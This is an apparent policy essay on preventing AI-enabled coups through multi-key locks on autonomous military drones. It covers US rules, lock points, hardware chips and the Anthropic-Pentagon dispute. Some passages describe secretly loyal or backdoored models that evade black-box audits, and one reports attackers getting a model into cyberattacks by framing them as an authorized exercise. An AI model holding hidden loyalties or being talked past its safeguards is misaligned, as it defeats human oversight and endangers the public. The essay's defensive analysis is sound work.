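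A Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians, may have gone further than this. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, operators directed the drone to the petrol station and its software then chose a target there, probably propane tanks. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators inferred this from the wreckage, which contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, and what looked like visual-recognition software. Wreckage is imperfect evidence of what the operators intended, and one strike doesn't establish how common such weapons are. But if the investigators are right, no approver could have checked the final target, because the software chose it after the operators had directed the drone to the station.

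Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the loss of communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, since a drone that can't act alone becomes useless when the enemy cuts its link. It adds that mistakes are also most dangerous when the link is cut, because nobody can call the drone back.

A lock that depends on a live link needs a rule for what happens when the link fails. If the drones stop, anyone with a powerful jammer can ground the government's force, and plotters could do this in the capital during a coup. If the drones carry on without approval, plotters can remove the lock by jamming the link. Approval before takeoff avoids this problem because the drone carries its signed order, but then nobody can reliably cancel the order before it expires.

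Drones are cheap enough that an army can expect to lose them every day, so it can't track them as it tracks nuclear warheads. Misplacing six warheads at Minot was a serious failure, but six drones could go missing in a war without anyone noticing. Ukraine turned to drones because it had fewer tanks and aircraft than Russia, and one estimate attributes about 70 percent of Russian casualties to drones, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The United States now wants cheap autonomous weapons in large numbers, and Annett and Giordano put one Pentagon group's funding request for autonomous warfare at almost $55 billion.

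Stolen drones would also be easier to use than stolen warheads. A thief may only have to replace the computer that checks the signatures, and the Zaporizhzhia wreckage suggests that a commercial one would work. If the swap took an hour, 50 technicians could convert 2,000 drones in 40 hours, which is less time than the Moscow coup lasted. The swap could take much longer, though, and the thieves would also need their own flight software, so they might find it easier to buy drones. A lock on cheap drones can therefore do more to stop a faction from commanding a whole force at once than to keep it from getting a few dozen drones.

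### The American rules

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has never been clearly defined, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that the directive does not require a human to approve every strike, though many people believe it does.

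The directive does require two extra reviews by senior officials for some autonomous weapons, one before development and another before fielding. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that officials can waive them for "urgent military need", and that in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet had to go through the process. According to DefenseScoop (2023), the rules exempt several defensive systems, including some that protect bases against sudden attacks. Neither review covers who may send a fielded weapon into the capital.

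On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. In early September the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that the deadline was about to pass, and on 23 September Wood and Hamilton were still working from the existing directive. By early December no revised text appeared to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or finished the revision and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

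The memorandum requires the new directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines the chain of command as a succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", and the word "lawful" might support an officer who refused to take part in a coup. But a directive built around the chain of command seems unlikely to give a key to a judge or a legislator.

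The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This is a sensible defence against a supplier with a hidden switch, but it also prevents the manufacturer from serving as an independent key holder. The order followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. By Liang's account, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to drop contract limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

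Congress may add its own rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang thought the bill's prospects were uncertain, and the House version left more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft's records would help to investigate a coup afterwards, but none of the safeguards Liang describes would require approval from outside the military.

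The Pentagon is bringing its drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new headquarters under a four-star officer should begin operating by October 2027. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has. A faction that wanted the military's drones now might have to win over people in several services. A single headquarters that also held the keys would make the faction's task easier. The Senate draft would keep some of the current division by leaving the use of the drones in operations to other commands.

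It also isn't settled which systems such rules should cover. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* for treating the whole chain of software that finds and selects targets as a weapon system. If that is right, a lock on each drone would leave out much of what needs protecting.

### Taking power without firing

A PAL prevents one event, a nuclear explosion, and the equivalent lock on a drone would prevent it from firing. But a coup may require very little shooting. In 1964, the plotters in Libreville took over the government without firing a shot.

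The vote to end martial law in Seoul in December 2024 shows how little force a faction might need. The motion required 151 of the National Assembly's 300 members, and 190 got into the building and voted for it. If machines had blocked the doors and kept 40 of those 190 outside, the motion would have failed. The machines would not have needed to fire, so a lock on their weapons would have made no difference. The lawmakers couldn't have been sure that the weapons were locked, and few people would try to push past an armed robot.

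Drones could help a coup without firing. They could follow opposition leaders, watch the roads into the capital or hover over a crowd until it went home. Jamming could cut off a parliament or a television station. The 2023 directive does not require senior review of autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, "non-kinetic" force against equipment. That exemption may be reasonable on a battlefield, but coup plotters have often tried to control communications, as the KGB did when it cut off Gorbachev's telephones in Crimea in 1991.

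A coup can also succeed through inaction. If automated units make up most of an army, a faction that can keep them in their hangars may need only a small number of soldiers loyal to it to seize power. A lock on firing doesn't prevent this, because it can't make drones defend the government.

### Decisions rare enough to lock

Supporters of locks can reply that key holders need not approve every flight, only decisions that are rare and slow enough for several people to consider properly. The best candidate is sending armed machines into the country's own cities, which democracies seldom do and which usually takes hours to organise. If the question came up ten times a year and five key holders each spent two hours on it each time, they would spend 100 person-hours a year. Approving every sortie of the 2,000 drones would take 300 person-hours a day.

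This addresses several of these problems. Key holders are less likely to rubber-stamp an unusual request, and two hours would give them time to ask who wants the deployment and why. They could sign while the machines were still at their bases, out of reach of most jamming. Unlike a rule about when machines may fire, a rule about where they may go would also apply to machines that only block a door, so it could catch a coup that needed no shots.

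But some machines have to be in the capital already. Air defences around government buildings must work every day and react within seconds, and the five-second proposal would exempt systems like these. A faction that controlled them would not need a deployment order, although machines that can shoot only at aircraft would be of limited use in a coup. Plotters could also disguise the deployment as parade security or an exercise, as the lieutenant in Libreville did with his "night manoeuvres". And after a real terrorist attack, two hours could seem far too long.

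Locking weapons only within a zone at home works much better for some countries than for others. The United States normally fights abroad, so its key holders could treat almost any armed deployment at home as exceptional. Ukraine's drones fight on Ukrainian territory every day, and Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the North Korean border. In such countries the locked zone might have to shrink to the government quarter, and the army would need to be able to defend even that at short notice.

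## What could be locked in an autonomous force

A government that wanted several key holders for its autonomous weapons would first have to choose which decisions they approve. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop judging AI by the question that dominates public debate, whether there is a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision to fire. Whether a pilot who gives orders to an unmanned wingman is "in the loop" depends on which steps one counts, and the phrase draws attention away from choices that people made long before the machine took off. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants people to exercise control at several stages of a system's development and use. He is writing about targeting, but the advice suits a state worried about coups, because plotters can get much of what they need before any machine fires.

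Five decisions seem suited to approval by several people: releasing machines from storage, authorizing missions, deploying armed machines at home, changing their software, and recalling them.

### Five places for a lock

Few armies need all their drones day to day. A government could keep the rest in depots, with the batteries or munitions stored separately, much as Pakistan reportedly stores its warheads. The depot command, the defence ministry and a legislative committee could each hold a key to release them. Before arming, a drone would check for a signed release with its serial number and a return date. After that date it could fly back to the depot but not start another mission. If 600 of 2,000 drones are in service, a faction that takes over the daily chain of command gets 600. That may still be enough for a coup, because drones in a locked depot can't oppose it, so the key holders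 must be able to release the other 1,400 quickly.

Mission authorizations would cover everyday use. Two officers from different commands could sign the authorization for a border patrol. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) suggests that larger changes in objectives should need more approvers. Each drone would check the signatures and the authorized area, time and limits on force. When the authorization expired, the drone should disarm its weapon and fly home, because a drone that stopped would come down where anyone could take it.

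The weakness is that each order may look harmless by itself. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, warns that a control that checks actions one at a time misses harm that comes from the sequence. Ten orders could each send a patrol of 20 drones to a different road into the capital, and every order could pass the check. Because each drone receives only its own order, each key holder's device would have to keep a running total of the drones sent to each area and require more signatures above a limit.

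Deployment at home is one of the few decisions that judges and opposition legislators would have time to consider. The machine would compare its position with a stored map of the locked zone and check for signatures from every branch of government. If the approval lapsed, it would leave by a planned route, or land and disarm if it couldn't. Davidson and his co-authors also suggest a stricter rule, which they call speculative, that fully autonomous weapons could never fire on the country's own citizens and the human army alone would deal with an insurrection. Plotters would have no key holders to corrupt under this rule, but the machine would have to tell a citizen from a foreign invader, which is much harder than checking coordinates. Plotters could also describe protesters as foreign agents.

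The manufacturer, an independent test centre and someone outside the defence ministry could each hold a key for approving software changes. At startup, the machine would check their signatures on its software and AI model. It would also reject any version older than the last one it ran, because an attacker might reinstall an old version with a known flaw. A lapsed approval shouldn't ground the whole force in a war, so the machine would keep running its last approved version. A government could still set an expiry date after which machines with unreviewed software lost permission to operate at home.

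Recall has to be quick, so it needs fewer signatures. Davidson and colleagues recommend a hard-coded remote off-switch under human control, so that shutdown doesn't depend on an AI model interpreting the order correctly. A machine that received a valid recall would return to base and disarm. If jamming blocked the recall, the machine's mission authorization would still expire at its set time. A recall should expire after perhaps 12 hours, so that someone with a stolen key couldn't ground loyal machines indefinitely, and the other key holders would need a way to cancel that key.

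### Four attackers

Davidson and colleagues match each of their proposed rules to the kind of coup it should prevent. They expect mandatory shared control by several officials to prevent a coup through a flawed command structure, in which the machines obey one person. They don't expect this rule to prevent every kind of coup, and rely mainly on buying from several independent suppliers to prevent secret loyalties, on better cyber defences to stop hackers, and on oversight of weapons development to prevent secretly built forces.

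The table applies that rule to all five lock points. It assumes that the equipment works as designed and that at least one required key belongs to someone the head of state can't dismiss.

| Lock point | Head of state | Military faction | Planted secret loyalty | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release from storage | Good | Good, until the faction breaks in and replaces the computers | Partial: disloyal machines stay locked up until someone releases them for ordinary work | Good: a network attack can't unpack a drone |
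| Mission authorization | Partial: a leader can request missions that look routine | Good, apart from missions already signed | Poor if the disloyal software does the checking | Partial: false position or time signals may revive an old permission |
| Deployment at home | Good: the request itself warns the other branches | Good, unless machines are already in the capital | Poor if the disloyal software does the checking | Partial: false position signals may hide the zone |
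| Software changes | Good | Good | Poor: holders may approve software without finding the loyalty | Good, unless the intruder steals keys or finds a flaw in the check |
| Recall | Partial: it can end a deployment, if the link works | Partial: one stolen key can ground loyal machines | Good only if the off-switch bypasses the AI model | Poor: the intruder may jam a recall or send a false one |

The locks work best against a military faction, which resembles rebels who have captured a bomb without its code. Their effectiveness against a head of state depends almost entirely on a key holder whom the leader can't dismiss.

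Intruders have recently become more dangerous. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a state-linked group had used its model to attack about thirty organisations. By Oktenli's account, the model did most of the work, from finding weaknesses to stealing passwords, and people intervened at only a few points. After a test in which an advanced model chained weaknesses across simulated company networks, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in mid-2026 that such models would reshape cyber operations within months.

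Neither case involved a weapon. Even a better hacker can't calculate a signature without the secret key, so an intruder would look for a flaw in the code that checks signatures or a way into the key holders' devices. Davidson and colleagues worry that if one company's AI designed most military systems, it might reuse the same software in all of them, and a few flaws could then expose most of the force to attack.

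### Whoever can change the software

A drone checks signatures with a short program and a list of public keys, both stored in its memory. Anyone who can install new software can add their own key to the list or make the program accept every order. The other four locks can therefore be no stronger than the lock on software.

If missions need approval from three of five holders, and each holder has an independent one in ten chance of joining a plot, the plotters have a 0.86 percent chance of getting enough approvals. If a single engineer with the same chance of joining can sign updates, the plotters' chance of controlling the drones rises to 10.8 percent. Requiring four of five holders to approve missions lowers that only to 10.0 percent. Requiring three of five people from a separate group to sign each update lowers it to 1.7 percent, even if missions still need only three approvals.

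The Chinese drone maker DJI has shown how easily a supplier can add or remove a limit. In January 2015, after a drone crashed on the White House lawn, DJI issued an update to stop its drones from flying over central Washington. In January 2025 it replaced its no-fly blocks across the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. DJI said that responsibility belonged with the operator, and American regulators had never required the blocks. The change was legal and DJI announced it openly, but no legislature or court had a say in either the 2015 or the 2025 decision.

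Oktenli argues that the lock that checks whether an action is authorized should be outside the AI model, ideally in hardware the model doesn't control. Otherwise, an enemy who can shape the model's inputs can often make it treat an unauthorized action as authorized. If approval doesn't arrive within a set time, the system should abort. A small separate computer could do this check and control power to the drone's motors and weapon.

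This would also make frequent updates easier to approve. A few test officials could approve a retrained AI model each week, while every branch of government would have to approve changes to the small computer, which might be needed only every few years. The design follows the PAL, which blocks a path the warhead needs. Electrical power is such a path in a drone, although a technician with the drone on a workbench could probably rewire it.

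### Locks in AI chips

The small computer would itself need a starting point that nobody can update, such as a key fixed permanently in a chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia already fuses keys into the H100, an AI chip for data centres, at the factory, and the chip uses them to verify its basic software when it starts. The chipmaker therefore decides which basic software the chip will accept. After the Crypto AG affair, a government would have reason to insist on its own key and to watch the factory install it.

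*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes a design for AI chips called flexHEG. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and enforce rules on how people use the chip. The owner alone or a quorum of states could set the rules. The chip might need an unexpired licence to run large computations, or it might encrypt an AI model so that only certain other chips could run it. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, perhaps by permanently blowing fuses. Later PALs respond to tampering in much the same way.

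A quorum that can withhold a licence resembles a panel of key holders, but a data centre whose licence runs out can slow down or stop without hurting anyone, while a drone that stops in the air will crash. Licensed chips might be more useful for controlling retraining. If retraining a military AI model required a licensed data centre, a faction that wanted to alter its drones would have to get past the quorum as well as the software key holders.

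Nobody could rely on such chips yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) described the work as early-stage and suggested that secure versions built into the chip itself might take three to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites researchers who call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven". In its own assessment, existing protections, which companies built for cloud customers, still fall well short of stopping a state that physically holds the chips, although the gap is narrowing. A faction inside an army would be a similar kind of attacker.

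### Loyalties the inspectors miss

Key holders can follow every rule and still sign software that contains a secret loyalty. The signatures and fingerprint would prove that a drone runs the version they approved, but not that this version has no secret loyalty.

Questioning a model seems to be a poor way to find out whether it has a secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes what it calls the first test models with narrow secret loyalties, which fall between a simple hidden trigger and a general commitment to someone's interests. Auditors tried five "black-box" methods, which examine only a model's responses. These methods, which included interrogation and automated testing, failed to detect the loyalties. The researchers also trained models on data that was only about 3 percent poisoned. These were laboratory models, and nobody has reported a secret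 loyalty in a military system.

*AI Integrity* (2026) finds that black-box tests are unlikely to detect even basic backdoors. It recommends that developers also examine a model's internal workings and test it throughout training, not only at the end. This is expensive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and attackers can design loyalties to evade known tests. However, Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams that could see the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. A test centre that holds a software key therefore needs the supplier's training data and code as well as the finished drone.

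The inspection may also come too late. In the scenario that most worries Davidson and colleagues, the head of an AI company has AI systems do nearly all of the company's research. He makes one generation secretly loyal to him, and it passes the loyalty on to the models it helps to build, including those that later design weapons. While people still do the research, dividing it among separate teams and having several people review all the code would make it harder to make the first generation secretly loyal.

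Their other remedy is to buy from several suppliers whose AI comes from separate projects. With four equal suppliers, one disloyal supplier would control a quarter of the machines, well above the tenth that Davidson thought might be enough for a coup. Getting below a tenth would take more than ten suppliers, which is probably impractical. But his estimate assumed that the other machines would do nothing, so four suppliers could still work if key holders could quickly send the other three quarters to stop the disloyal ones.

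### Suppliers who keep some control

A supplier can have open influence over the weapons it supplies. After the United States paused military aid to Ukraine in March 2025, European commentators asked whether Washington could switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. The Pentagon office in charge of the aircraft said there was no kill switch, and no public evidence contradicts this. But most buyers depend on the United States for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the aircraft recognise threats. Cutting these off would weaken an air force over weeks or months, which is too slow to affect most coups, but a hostile software update could have an effect overnight.

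A supplier that openly insists on limits risks losing Pentagon business, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. The company refused to drop its contract limits in February 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that relays Al Jazeera and Reuters. On 3 March the defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which let him bar its products from Pentagon contracts.

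The courts disagreed about this. In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The California case depended on a law about sabotage by an adversary, while the appeals court applied a broader one that covers manipulation by "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

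The appeals court's reasoning about training matters most for locks. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. This fits the worry about secret loyalties, since a supplier shapes a machine's behavior before the buyer receives it. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and the ruling lets the Pentagon treat those as a security risk too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government might now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A manufacturer that tried to act as an independent key holder could expect similar treatment.

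The dispute also weakens the case for contract terms as a safeguard. Davidson and colleagues count them among the safeguards that a government can't remove alone, because it can't rewrite a supplier's terms. Anthropic kept its terms, but the Pentagon excluded the company and told some contractors to remove its products. Anthropic's terms don't limit what the Pentagon does with another company's model.

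### Machines that refuse

An autonomous weapon might also refuse an unlawful order without waiting for a key holder to object. Davidson and colleagues want military AI trained to follow the law and to refuse illegal orders even when a commander insists they are legal. This would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide now. A signature check can't catch a misleading order that is validly signed, but a drone trained this way could still hold fire when it saw the target.

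Many officers would object that such a weapon takes control away from people. American policy calls for human judgment over the use of force, and a drone that overrules its commander replaces that judgment with its own. Armies also need weapons that work when ordered. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court accepted this concern in the Anthropic case. The Pentagon had evidence that Anthropic's model had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

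The objection is strong for combat abroad but much weaker for an order to surround a parliament. Soldiers can die within minutes if a machine wrongly refuses a strike, whereas there is usually time to send people instead if it wrongly refuses to deploy in the capital. A legislature could therefore approve a short list of domestic orders that machines must refuse. People would still make the decision, only earlier, which fits DiNapoli's view that control can come at several stages.

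Refusal is also easier to defeat than a signature check. The group behind the 2025 cyberattacks got Anthropic's model to cooperate by presenting the attacks as part of an authorized defensive exercise. Plotters with a copy of a drone's AI model could try thousands of cover stories until one worked. Davidson and colleagues add that a machine trained to follow the letter of the law might accept a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

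Someone must also decide what the law means when, for example, a president and a parliament each claim to be acting legally. Davidson and colleagues consider three answers and find a danger in each:

- The machine follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules. The authors could then have hidden intentions that nobody else can see in the text.
- It follows a committee's rulings. The committee could then stage a coup itself.
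- It makes its own reading of the text. A plotter could then exploit a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

One recommendation is to test machines on as many strange cases as possible before deployment. This would reduce surprises but wouldn't settle who is right in a real constitutional crisis. A tendency to refuse is part of the software, so anyone who controls the software signing keys can install a version trained not to refuse. Refusal could be a useful second barrier against an order with stolen or coerced signatures, but it can't replace the keys.

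### Leaders who remove the locks, and forces that never had any

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they still expect the safeguards to help. Other institutions may defend rules that protect them, and a leader will find it harder to justify scrapping a rule that barely burdens the army. Davidson and colleagues also think many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance, so removing easy chances might prevent most attempts. This last argument is probably the best reason to install locks early. A leader who has to replace judges and change the machines' public keys before giving an unlawful order needs time, and the other branches may notice.

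They acknowledge "significant uncertainty" about which rules would work best, and their scenarios depend on AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote in 2025. They designed their remedies for democracies, where courts and legislatures already have some independence.

Locks on the official force don't cover weapons that someone builds outside it. Davidson and colleagues describe a head of state who abuses procurement to build a personal guard, and a company executive who orders a robot workforce to make an army of tiny drones. Building an army today takes so many people that it is almost impossible to hide. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this obstacle by automating first the design of weapons and then their manufacture. Current factories are far from this, and even an automated plant would need materials, electricity and a place to test its weapons, which outsiders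 might spot.

They propose that both the legislature and the executive oversee powerful weapons research. Inspectors would judge a factory by what it could make, because a plant that builds general-purpose drones might switch quickly to armed ones. But inspectors could miss something, and thieves or foreign suppliers could provide unlocked machines.

The official force would then have to stop the unlocked one, and its own locks could delay it. If 200 unlocked drones appeared over the capital at night, the official force's 2,000 locked drones could not respond until the key holders authorized them.
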